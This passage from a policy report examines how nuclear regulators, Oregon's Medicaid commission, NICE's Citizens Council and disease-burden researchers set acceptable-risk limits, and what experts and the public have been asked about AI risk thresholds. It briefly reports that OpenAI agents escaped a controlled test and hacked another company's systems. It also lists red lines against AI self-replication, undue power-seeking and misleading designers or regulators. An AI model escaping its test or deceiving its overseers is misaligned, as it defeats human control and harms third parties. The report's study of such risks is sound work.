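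Panel members, though, have agreed to sit through arguments, so they resemble the participants who had the open conversation more than the ones who chatted for eight weeks. A panel also records their answers at the end, when any persuasion is strongest. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. By then, a panel's recommendation could be in force and its members largely back to their earlier views. Organisers can check for this by asking members the same questions again some months later.

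### Protecting a panel that uses AI

Telling people that they are talking to an AI, which EU law has required of chatbot providers since August 2026, does not seem to protect them from being persuaded by it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 with one. Nearly everyone knew the chatbot was an AI anyway. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, support rose by 6.3 points.

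A general warning may do almost as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that developers and others can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. This roughly halved the change in participants' political attitudes. Disclosure may matter less for factual beliefs. In an experiment covered in *Just the Facts* (2026), AI talked people out of conspiracy theories, and telling them in advance that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. Organisers might not want to weaken AI's correction of false beliefs, since false beliefs about AI would spoil a panel's judgement of risk. But they cannot rely on a warning to make people resist false claims.

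The main safeguard for AI mediators is letting participants check how the system has understood them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing people the system's predictions of their preferences so that they can correct any errors. They also suggest dividing a group of 1,000 into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in stages, so that anyone can see where an opinion dropped out. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that automated summaries tend to omit uncommon views and understate disagreement, and wants independent testers to bar any tool that preserves dissent less well than human summarisers do.

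In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels quotes a plan by the political theorist Hélène Landemore. It begins with a quick worldwide consultation, run by AI, to produce a first draft of what people want from the technology. People would then test the draft in online discussions with AI facilitators, and citizens' assemblies could later amend or replace it. This order gives people the last word, though the first draft may still determine which questions the assemblies discuss. Organisers of a risk panel could guard against this by having a few groups start without the draft and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

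## How have other fields used groups to decide what risk to accept?

Governments were asking groups about acceptable risk long before AI companies wrote safety frameworks. Nuclear regulators had to decide how much danger a power station may impose on its neighbours, and health agencies had to decide whose illness to prioritise when money was short. Sometimes the group's answer changed the result, but more often officials chose a rule and then invited comments, which changed the details more easily than the central number.

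### Britain's bands of tolerable risk

In the 1980s Britain held a long public inquiry into whether to build Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, the lawyer who ran it, reported in 1986 that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that people had too little information to understand how regulators judged nuclear safety. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. The HSE published a first version in 1988 and a revised one, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, in 1992.

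A working group of officials wrote the guidelines, with advice from seven outsiders, including a psychologist and a specialist in software reliability. The guidelines divide risks to individuals into three bands. Risks above an upper limit are intolerable, and no ordinary benefit can justify them. Risks below a much lower limit are broadly acceptable, and the regulator asks for no further improvement as long as precautions stay in place. Between the two limits, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, a rule called ALARP. The HSE uses "tolerating" a risk to mean living with it for the sake of a benefit while continuing to look for ways to reduce it.

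The HSE chose its figures mostly by looking at risks that people already ran.

| Annual risk of death | What the figure marks | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Highest tolerable risk for workers | About the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| 1 in 10,000 | Highest tolerable risk to a member of the public from a large industrial plant | Ten times lower than for workers, and about the risk of dying in a traffic accident |
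| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear stations | A proposal from a later public inquiry |
| 1 in a million | Top of the broadly acceptable band | About the risk of being electrocuted at home |

ALARP matters most in the middle band, where an operator must pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. English judges set out this test in 1949, after part of a mine roadway collapsed and killed a man. Suppose that 1,000 people live near a plant, that each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being killed by it each year, and that a new valve would halve this risk for the plant's remaining 40 years. On average, the valve would prevent one death. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million and the valve costs £5 million, it would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. But the neighbours' risk is close to the upper limit, so the HSE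 would probably still expect the operator to buy the valve. It would not expect this if each neighbour's risk were 1 in 2 million.

The HSE invited comments on the 1988 version and published all of them. The guidelines then came up at another public inquiry, into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point in Somerset, where the inspector, Michael Barnes, wanted the limit for members of the public to be 1 in 100,000. The HSE read this as a condition for approving that one station. After the comments and the inquiry, it kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general, but adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, which it thought could meet the stricter level. It declined to make his proposed average of 1 in 5,000 for workers a regulatory standard, because an operator could change the average by changing which people it counted.

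The Health and Safety Executive wrote that weighing the benefits of nuclear power against its risks was a matter for Parliament and the public. But its limits rest largely on risks that people already run. Otway and Cohen had criticised Chauncey Starr's use of this kind of evidence. Drivers accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the road partly because they benefit directly from the journey, while people living near a factory benefit less directly from it.

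### Safety goals for American reactors

In 1954, the US Congress told nuclear regulators to provide "adequate protection" for the public and left them to define it. For two decades, they judged reactors safe enough without putting a figure on the remaining risk. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025, describes how this changed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, when a presidential commission urged the regulator to explain its aims.

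The agency's standing panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, produced a trial set of goals in 1980. The committee made an explicit value judgement that early deaths in a single accident should count for more than the same number spread over many accidents. It raised the number of deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths at once would count as about 4,000. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry trade body, suggested that the neighbour most exposed to a plant should face a risk of death below 1 in 100,000 a year. Starr, by then at the electricity industry's research institute, proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000.

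In 1981 the NRC held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published draft goals for comment in February 1982, issued a revised version in 1983 for a two-year trial, and adopted the final version in August 1986. The final goals say in words that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life and health, and that its risks to society should be no worse than those of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives give the first of these a measure:

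- An average person living within a mile of the plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents.
- People living within ten miles should face a risk of fatal cancer from the plant of no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other causes of cancer.

If about 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, the accident objective allows 5 in 10 million. Cancer kills around 2 in 1,000, so the cancer objective allows 2 in a million. The NRC reasoned that people would have no special concern about living near a plant that added so little risk. Because each limit is a fraction of other risks, it falls when safer roads or better medicine reduce those risks.

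The 0.1% figure was already in the 1982 draft, and it never changed. But after comments from the advisory committee, the public and industry, the NRC eased what operators had to do beyond meeting it. The 1982 draft called for risks to society to be "as low as reasonably achievable", and for officials to weigh the cost of further improvements even at plants that met the numerical limits. The 1983 version dropped that phrase and ended the weighing once a plant met all the objectives. The 1983 version averaged cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, so distant residents with almost no exposure lowered the average and obscured the higher risk to people close by. The NRC later made this measure stricter by cutting the distance to ten miles, following a review by its own staff that the advisory committee supported.

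In this case the committee of experts clearly influenced how the goals developed. The public could comment, but nobody asked a representative group whether the fraction should be 0.1%, 1% or 0.01%. The officials who chose the fraction were at least unusually open about their reasons.

The goals are not binding on individual plants. The NRC used them mainly to develop guidelines for deciding when a safety upgrade is worth requiring at an existing plant. In 1987 the advisory committee recommended using the goals to judge whether the agency's rules as a whole were good enough, and using the rules to make decisions about particular plants. The Commission supported this. Regulators have therefore never had to base a licensing decision on a calculated chance of a few in ten million, which is probably wise because such calculations are so uncertain.

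### Oregon's ranking of treatments

Oregon gave ordinary people a much larger part, but had problems when it turned their answers into a formula. In 1989 the state legislature wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to about 118,000 more residents and pay for it by covering fewer treatments. It created a volunteer commission of five doctors, a public health nurse, a social services worker and four health care consumers to rank treatments from most to least important. Legislators would then decide how far down the list to fund, but could not change the order.

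The commission looked for public values in three ways. It held twelve hearings, a civic group ran about 50 community meetings on its behalf, and a university survey team telephoned 1,001 Oregonians. The survey asked people to rate how bad it would be to live with particular symptoms and limitations, such as shortness of breath or hearing loss. Doctors estimated how likely each treatment was to relieve or prevent them. The commission then ranked each pairing of a condition and a treatment by a ratio:

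cost per unit of benefit = cost of treatment / (improvement in quality of life × years it lasts)

For example, a hypothetical $50 treatment that improves a minor complaint by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for five years costs $200 per unit of benefit. A hypothetical $20,000 operation that saves a young patient's life and adds 0.8 for 40 years costs $625 per unit. The minor treatment ranks higher on cost per unit, although the operation does 128 times as much good for the person who has it.

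The Oregon commission's first list, in 1990, had results like this throughout. DiPrete and Coffman, in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, recall that it conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner, both doctors and lay members. The list ranked correcting teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking above moderately effective treatments for very serious illnesses. It placed surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, both of which can kill without treatment, close to capping a tooth.

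David Hadorn, a doctor whose way of classifying treatments the commission had considered, argued in 1991 that the formula had collided with the "rule of rescue", the strong sense that we must save an identifiable person whose life is in danger, whatever the cost. Bad data may also have contributed, since the information on outcomes was still incomplete in the spring of 1990, according to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991). But better data would not have fixed a gap in the survey. The formula assumed that many small improvements could add up to outweigh one life, and the survey asked people to rate how bad various conditions were without asking whether they agreed with that assumption.

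The commissioners dropped the ratio and ranked 17 broad categories of care, guided mainly by what they had heard in public. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery from a sudden illness came first, maternity care came second, and treatments that do little or nothing for quality of life came last. The commissioners ranked treatments within each category by expected benefit, then moved some by hand where the order still looked wrong.

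In 1992 the federal government rejected the plan. Its lawyers argued that a survey of the general public might reflect prejudice against people with disabilities, since healthy people may rate life with a disability as worse than disabled people do. The state had to remove the survey data. DiPrete and Coffman write that this also ruled out most objective measures of health outcomes, so the commissioners had to rely on their own judgement. The decision was meant to protect a minority from the public's biases, but it also moved influence from 1,001 survey respondents to eleven appointees.

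The plan was for people on low incomes, but fewer than a tenth of the people who came to the community meetings had incomes below the poverty line, and more than half worked in health care. So although members of the public influenced the order of the categories, the people who would lose or gain coverage had little part in it.

Oregon kept the list, and the commission has revised it regularly since 1993. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) describes the version in force from January 2008, which ranks nine categories and puts more emphasis on prevention and chronic illness. It uses a formula again, but this time the commissioners first weighted each category by their view of its importance, from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for inconsequential care. They then multiplied the weight by scores for matters such as suffering and effectiveness, and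 used cost only to break ties. The savings have been modest, because the covered services cost about 90% of what covering the whole list would.

### NICE and its Citizens Council

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments to pay for. It usually measures their benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health or a longer period in poorer health. For many years, NICE generally recommended treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

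In 2002 NICE set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public to advise on the value judgements behind such decisions. Recruiters chose them from volunteers to reflect the population in characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity, and left out people who worked for the NHS or the drug industry. Members served for up to three years. Each meeting lasted two or three days and dealt with a single question from NICE. Members heard from experts with conflicting views, questioned them, discussed the question and produced a report. When members disagreed, the report gave the number on each side.

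The first question, about what NICE should consider when judging clinical need, was too broad. Celia Davies, Margaret Wetherell and Elizabeth Barnett, who observed the early meetings, found that real deliberation was hard to achieve. Later questions were narrower and came with worked examples.

The Council shaped policy most clearly in 2003, when it considered the question of age. It concluded that NICE should value health equally at every age, and should consider age only where it predicts how well a treatment will work or how risky it will be. The Council rejected some economists' argument that a year of health should count for more in a young adult, who supports children and earns a living, than in an old person. NICE wrote the Council's position into *Social Value Judgements*, the principles its committees had to follow.

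NICE did not always follow the Council. In 2006 most members favoured some form of the rule of rescue, under which the NHS would sometimes pay exceptional amounts to save a person in immediate danger. NICE declined to adopt it. It explained in its 2008 principles that money spent on a rescue is taken from other patients, who are usually anonymous and have nobody to argue for them. That argument is serious and perhaps right, but the Council had also heard it and reached a different conclusion.

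Influence is harder to trace where NICE eventually did what the Council had suggested. In 2004 most members thought the NHS could justify paying more for drugs for very rare diseases, and NICE began a separate programme for such treatments in 2013. In 2008 members wanted NICE to give more weight to severe illness. The following year, NICE introduced more generous rules for treatments that extend life near its end, and in 2022 it replaced them with extra weight for severity. A government review of cancer drugs and pressure from patients and companies also pushed NICE in this direction.

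The Council advised on the principles for applying NICE's limit, but NICE never asked it how much a QALY should be worth. In 2008, for example, NICE asked when committees should depart from the usual range. In December 2025 the British government announced that the range would rise to between £25,000 and £35,000 as part of an agreement with the United States on drug prices.

The Council stopped meeting in the mid-2010s. NICE now runs occasional public discussions under the name NICE Listens.

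### Weighing disabilities

The Global Burden of Disease study compares the damage that different diseases do around the world. To measure illness and death on the same scale, its researchers give each condition a disability weight, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 count as much as two years of life lost. A small panel of health professionals met in Geneva to choose the weights for the first full study, published in 1996. Since 2010, the weights have come from surveys of tens of thousands of people.

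The Geneva panel used two forms of a method called the person trade-off. In the first, members chose between giving an extra year of life to 1,000 healthy people and giving it to a larger number of blind people. A member who was indifferent between helping 1,000 healthy people and helping 2,000 blind people had in effect given blindness a weight of 1 − 1,000/2,000, or 0.5. In the second, members chose between the extra year for 1,000 healthy people and curing some number of blind people. If the same member was indifferent at 2,500 cures, the weight was 1,000/2,500, or 0.4. The organisers showed members such mismatches and had them adjust their answers until the two weights agreed. After discussion, the panel settled on weights for 22 conditions, which served as reference points for hundreds of others.

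Trude Arnesen and Erik Nord objected in 1999 that this procedure excluded a common moral view. Many people think that extending a blind person's life is worth as much as extending a sighted person's, and also that curing blindness is valuable. The first belief implies a weight of zero and the second a weight above zero, so the procedure would have treated these people as inconsistent and pressed them to change their answers. Consistency checks are among the few tests available for normative judgements, but they carry over any bias in the theory that defines what counts as consistent.

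For the 2010 study, Joshua Salomon and colleagues surveyed 30,230 people, some at home in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania, some by telephone in the United States, and the rest online. Each respondent read or heard short descriptions of two people with health problems and said which person was healthier. The researchers used how often people agreed to rank 220 conditions and estimate the distances between them, since near-unanimous answers suggest a large gap. Some online respondents also compared programmes that prevented deaths with programmes that prevented lasting illness. The researchers used those answers to place the conditions on a scale from 0 to 1.

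Results from the different countries were strikingly similar, with a correlation of at least 0.9 between most of the separate surveys and the pooled answers, and 0.75 for Bangladesh. But many of the new weights were far from the Geneva panel's. The researchers then ran more surveys in four European countries and rewrote some of the descriptions, which gave a further set of weights for the 2013 study. These are approximate figures for four conditions:

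| Condition | Geneva panel | 2010 surveys | 2013 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Complete hearing loss | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Paralysis of the legs, with treatment | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The Geneva panel and the survey respondents answered different questions, so comparing their answers does not show that the public considers disability less serious than health professionals do. The panel decided who should get scarce help, while the respondents judged who was healthier. A person may think an infertile woman is perfectly healthy and still believe that the health service should treat her.

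The weight for deafness rose more than sixfold between 2010 and 2013, mostly because the description was reworded. The earlier version covered little more than the inability to hear, while the later one also mentioned difficulty in communicating and its emotional effects. Anyone who asks a panel about an AI catastrophe will have to write a similar description, and a few extra words about the consequences could affect the answer as much as the choice of panel.

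A new group changed the numbers more in this case than in the other four, and later rounds of the study have largely kept the survey weights. Any particular company or government also had less at stake here than in the other cases, because the weights are used in statistics and nobody needs them to get a licence.

### Can AI borrow another industry's limit?

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. It finds that government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, while companies have to prove that their products meet the standard. AI companies mostly do both jobs. The paper makes a good case for dividing the work the same way in AI. Applying the other fields' numerical limits to AI is harder, as the example of aviation shows.

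The American limit that Koessler and colleagues cite, one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, came from accident records. When regulators worked out the figure, serious accidents linked to the aircraft or its operation happened about once in a million flight-hours. Roughly a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one in 10 million flight-hours. Engineers wanted new designs to be no worse than that, and assumed that an airliner might have about 100 different ways to fail catastrophically. They divided the allowance equally, which gave a separate limit of one in a billion for each type of failure. The limit was therefore based on the safety record that passengers were already accepting.

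Nobody can check such a rate by flying, because one aircraft would need to stay in the air for more than 100,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours and so does an independent backup, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This works because engineers have tested thousands of pumps and know how they break, and because one pump's failure doesn't cause the other's.

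None of this holds for advanced AI yet. There is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a starting rate, and a general-purpose model can do harm in more ways than anyone can list. Its safeguards are also unlikely to fail independently, because an attacker who gets around one may use the same trick on the next. The Health and Safety Executive warned in 1992 about a milder form of this problem in ordinary software. Designers working separately on the same complex task sometimes made similar mistakes, so adding a second program gave less protection than adding a second pump.

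The 0.1% rule is even harder to apply to misuse, the concern behind many of the AI companies' thresholds. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks, and dealt with them separately. Applying the rule to AI misuse would extend it to the kind of danger the NRC excluded.

The size of the population matters too. Under the British bands, a risk of 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for somebody who lives near a plant, but an AI system that imposed that risk on all eight billion people would kill about 8,000 of them in an average year. The HSE recognised that limits for individuals do not cover large accidents. Based on the risk standards for London's flood barrier and the industrial sites on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, it cautiously suggested that 1 in 1,000 a year might be the most that society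 would tolerate for an accident that could kill hundreds or thousands of people. Over a century, that yearly chance adds up to almost 10%, and few people would accept those odds for a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity.

At a workshop on AI thresholds during the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, some participants defended borrowing from other fields by pointing out that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its limits. The history supports this. A British engineer, F. R. Farmer, proposed a limit on the frequency and size of radioactive releases in 1967, about a decade after the first commercial reactors opened. In 1973, American regulatory staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. A full method for estimating the risk from such reactors did not exist until 1975, when the US government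 published its Reactor Safety Study.

Early risk figures prompted debate and probably encouraged the development of methods for measuring risk against them. But nineteen years passed between Farmer's proposal and the American safety goals, and even then the goals did not determine whether a plant could run. In the meantime, regulators relied on pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that a severe accident would happen and required a containment building and a distant site that would protect the public anyway. A capability threshold works in much the same way, since the developer assumes that somebody will try to misuse a dangerous ability and adds safeguards without first calculating how likely an attack is.

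ALARP may be easier to apply to AI than any numerical risk limit, because it requires an operator to keep reducing a risk even when nobody can estimate it precisely. But it depends on a regulator who can say what a reasonable company would do. The HSE could draw on established engineering practice and inspectors who visited the plants, while AI has few such settled practices. Someone would also have to decide when the burden of delaying or restricting a model becomes grossly disproportionate to the danger, a value judgement that British law has largely left to regulators and courts.

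## What have experts and the public been asked about AI risk?

The safety limits for aircraft and nuclear plants do not transfer easily to AI, so somebody will have to judge AI's risks directly. Since 2023, researchers, companies and pollsters have asked thousands of people about those risks. Most of the questions concern what worries people, how chatbots should behave or which laws to pass, and hardly anyone has asked how large a risk would be acceptable.

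### What experts think of thresholds

In autumn 2024, researchers from GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ran the first survey about thresholds for advanced AI. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, describe how they invited 379 people. Of these, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. In all, 166 took part and 116 finished. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are some of the averages:

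| Question | Answer | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who should set thresholds? | Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| | Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| | Governments alone | −0.42 |
| | AI companies now, governments later | −1.03 |
| | AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| Who should give input? | Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| | Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| | AI companies | 1.12 |
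| | People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| | The public | 0.66 |
| What should a risk threshold rest on? | Surveys of experts | 0.63 |
| | Thresholds from other industries | 0.61 |
| | Cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| | Risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |

The experts wanted thresholds set by panels that included governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected, not by companies alone. The statement was easy to agree with because it did not explain how such a panel would choose its members or settle disagreements.

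The public scored lower than any other source of input, including the AI companies. Some respondents doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much. That is a good reason to let specialists estimate the risks, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

The statement about expert opinion described surveys that ask a diverse set of experts what level of risk they consider acceptable, which is a value judgment. The questionnaire had no matching statement about surveying the public. Its only statement about ordinary people's tolerance covered the risks they seem to accept in activities such as driving, the kind of evidence Chauncey Starr used. The lukewarm response to that statement is therefore weak evidence about whether experts would want to ask the public directly.

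The experts' preferred structure looks much like Britain's bands of tolerable risk. They supported a threshold above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and a lower one below which no further safeguards are necessary (0.91). For risks between the two, they thought companies should reduce risk until the cost became grossly disproportionate (0.90). They also wanted separate thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22). But none of the 98 statements included a figure for any of these limits.

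They were less sure what should happen when a system exceeds a risk threshold. Most agreed that the company should examine the system further before deploying it (1.49). Another statement was that, because risk estimates are unreliable, crossing a threshold should not trigger a strict rule such as a ban on release. The average response was 0.00. This statement was not among the five that divided experts most, so the average probably reflects many mild answers more than two opposed camps. Schuett had earlier co-written the GovAI paper that recommended using risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them. The experts agreed that thresholds should inform decisions (1.22) and were neutral on average about whether they should determine them.

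Respondents from companies differed from the rest on some points. For example, they were neutral on average (−0.08) about deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, while everyone else averaged 0.70. But the published averages are consistent with 12 company respondents and 33 others, which suggests that the comparison rests on very few people.

Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. Respondents may have understood the terms differently. They were also never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and a long questionnaire on the subject may have implied that they are.

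The team also ran a public consultation on the OECD's AI website from July to October 2024, with six open questions, none of which asked how much risk would be acceptable. Anyone could log in and comment, but the 45 people who did included Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, and several authors of papers on thresholds. On how to set limits, 12 people stressed expert assessment and eight stressed public consultation. One commenter objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

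A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, came a little closer. In results published in 2025, 77% of the 475 respondents prioritized designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over directly pursuing human-level AI. They did not have to say what risk-benefit profile they would accept.

### Experts who named limits

Some small groups of experts have gone further and named limits themselves. The best-known attempt came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In March 2024, invited scientists and policy specialists met in Beijing and issued a joint statement. Its signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The group discussed and signed the statement but published no votes or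 minority opinions.

The statement proposes five red lines, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its power and influence unduly
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
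- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

It is impressive that scientists from rival countries agreed on this list, but words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave much of the judgement to whoever applies it. In 2026, for example, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Whether such agents cross the fourth line depends on how much damage counts as serious and on what else they could have done.

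A strict reading of the red line would also forbid things that companies now do deliberately. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, to a vetted group of organisations working on cyber defence. If the model could use that ability to cause serious losses without human direction, the red line would forbid it whatever the safeguards. Anthropic instead treated the ability as a reason to restrict access. Some of the scientists who signed the statement may not have wanted to prohibit defensive uses, and a panel would need to settle such cases before adopting the list.

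In a non-binding statement in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. They left it to governments to choose the red lines.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Deepika Raman, Nada Madkour and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to help companies keep the promises made in Seoul, which required them to define intolerable risks but didn't explain how. They proposed thresholds for some of the risks in eight categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; model autonomy; persuasion and manipulation; deception; toxicity; discrimination; and socioeconomic disruption.

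Raman and colleagues based these recommendations on existing research and case studies rather than a panel survey. They advised companies to leave safety margins and to aim for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", because some of the harm would happen before the data were complete. Readers who disagree can see which step of the reasoning to challenge, but the judgements about what is intolerable are those of five people. A panel could use the recommendations as a draft if its members were free to reject the premises as well as edit the numbers.

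### What worries the public

Early public consultations tried to identify the risks that mattered most to people. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. OpenAI agreed beforehand to consider and respond to the results. Participants saw two statements at a time about what it would take to make AI safe, and chose the one they preferred. They could also add statements of their own. The researchers scored each statement by how often participants chose it (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023).

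The highest-scoring statement was a concern about relying too heavily on technology that people do not understand, and the second was a call for sufficient regulation. The lowest-scoring was a call to remove regulations and let AI "run wild". When the researchers sorted the statements into 15 groups, the top three were about oversight, understanding and governance. Misuse came fourth, and fears about advanced AI, such as systems taking over, came sixth.

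The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, but participants wrote all of the top five, which is good evidence for letting panel members add their own concerns. The organisers also removed some statements, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL", because they could not act on it. That made sense for an exercise meant to produce tests for OpenAI's models, but doing the same on a panel about acceptable risk would remove the answer of anyone who thinks no risk is acceptable.

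Six participants later discussed the results with OpenAI. One said satellite navigation had left people unable to remember a route and feared that AI chatbots would leave them unable to think independently. In its written response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and listed work already under way, such as grants for experiments in public input. It did not commit to a specific change or a date.

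By 2026, polls were asking much starker questions. In September, researchers at Anthropic publicly warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and several polls followed within weeks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, though they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend in Britain.

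The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Across all six countries, an average of 12% thought destruction almost certain, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), by the Ukrainian news site Irtafax. In every country, more than half of respondents chose one of the three answers expressing the most worry.

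In Rethink Priorities' first poll in 2023, by contrast, two-thirds of Americans called extinction from AI "not at all likely". Opinion has probably shifted, but the questions differed, and the 2026 poll was taken during a week of alarming headlines. Its answers are also hard to turn into forecasts, because one person may call a one-in-a-thousand risk of the end of humanity "moderate" and another may use the same word for one in four.

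Even a precise forecast would show only how dangerous people think AI is, not how much danger they would accept. In the Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk, but 48% wanted to pause the development of more powerful systems. So at least 15% of the sample saw such a risk but did not choose a pause, although some of them may have been undecided.

### How people want models to behave

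Public input has changed what AI companies do mainly on the question of how a model should respond to its users. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles, which at that time its own staff had chosen. Participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people propose statements and vote on one another's, and contributed 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

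Polis sorts voters into groups with similar opinions, and the researchers favoured statements that had support across the groups. They turned these statements into a public constitution, which shared about half of its content with Anthropic's own constitution but put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic then trained one small model on each version. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social characteristics, including age, disability and nationality.

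The experiment had one small, traceable effect on a product. For its Claude 3 models, released in March 2024, Anthropic added a principle from the public constitution that encourages respect for the rights of disabled people. The principle followed directly from what participants had written. The method could not easily produce a risk threshold because, like the Habermas Machine, it favours statements with broad support, which can be vague.

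OpenAI ran a separate programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, which gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of consulting the public. The company reported on the results in January 2024 and set up a team to continue the work. In August 2025 it published a study in which more than 1,000 people from different countries ranked possible answers to contentious requests and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, and found broad agreement. It changed some passages where the two differed, and rejected or postponed other changes.

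James Fishkin's group at Stanford has used deliberative polling to study the same kind of question. In October 2023 it ran a forum with Meta for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. One subject was how far chatbots should behave like people. Participants generally accepted chatbots that seemed human or drew on a user's past conversations, as long as the user knew. Meta held a second forum in 2024, and the Stanford group later worked with several companies, including Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, to organise one on AI agents.

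These forums showed that people in different countries can discuss AI in detail, and their before-and-after surveys measure considered opinion better than an ordinary poll does. But they cost much more than a poll, and outsiders cannot easily trace a particular product decision to them. They have also mostly concerned matters that a company can adjust cheaply, such as when a chatbot should disclose something. Deciding whether to release a model at all would put much more of the company's money at stake, and none of these forums tested whether a company would follow the public's answer on such a question.

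### Which rules people want

Polls about laws come closer to the question of acceptable risk, because a rule usually trades some benefit for safety. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports one of the more careful examples. On 10 and 11 June, the institute, a research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters through opt-in online panels. It weighted the results by characteristics such as age, education and 2024 vote, and gave a margin of error of 4.2 points. Most questions asked respondents to choose between two policies, each presented with the strongest objection to it.

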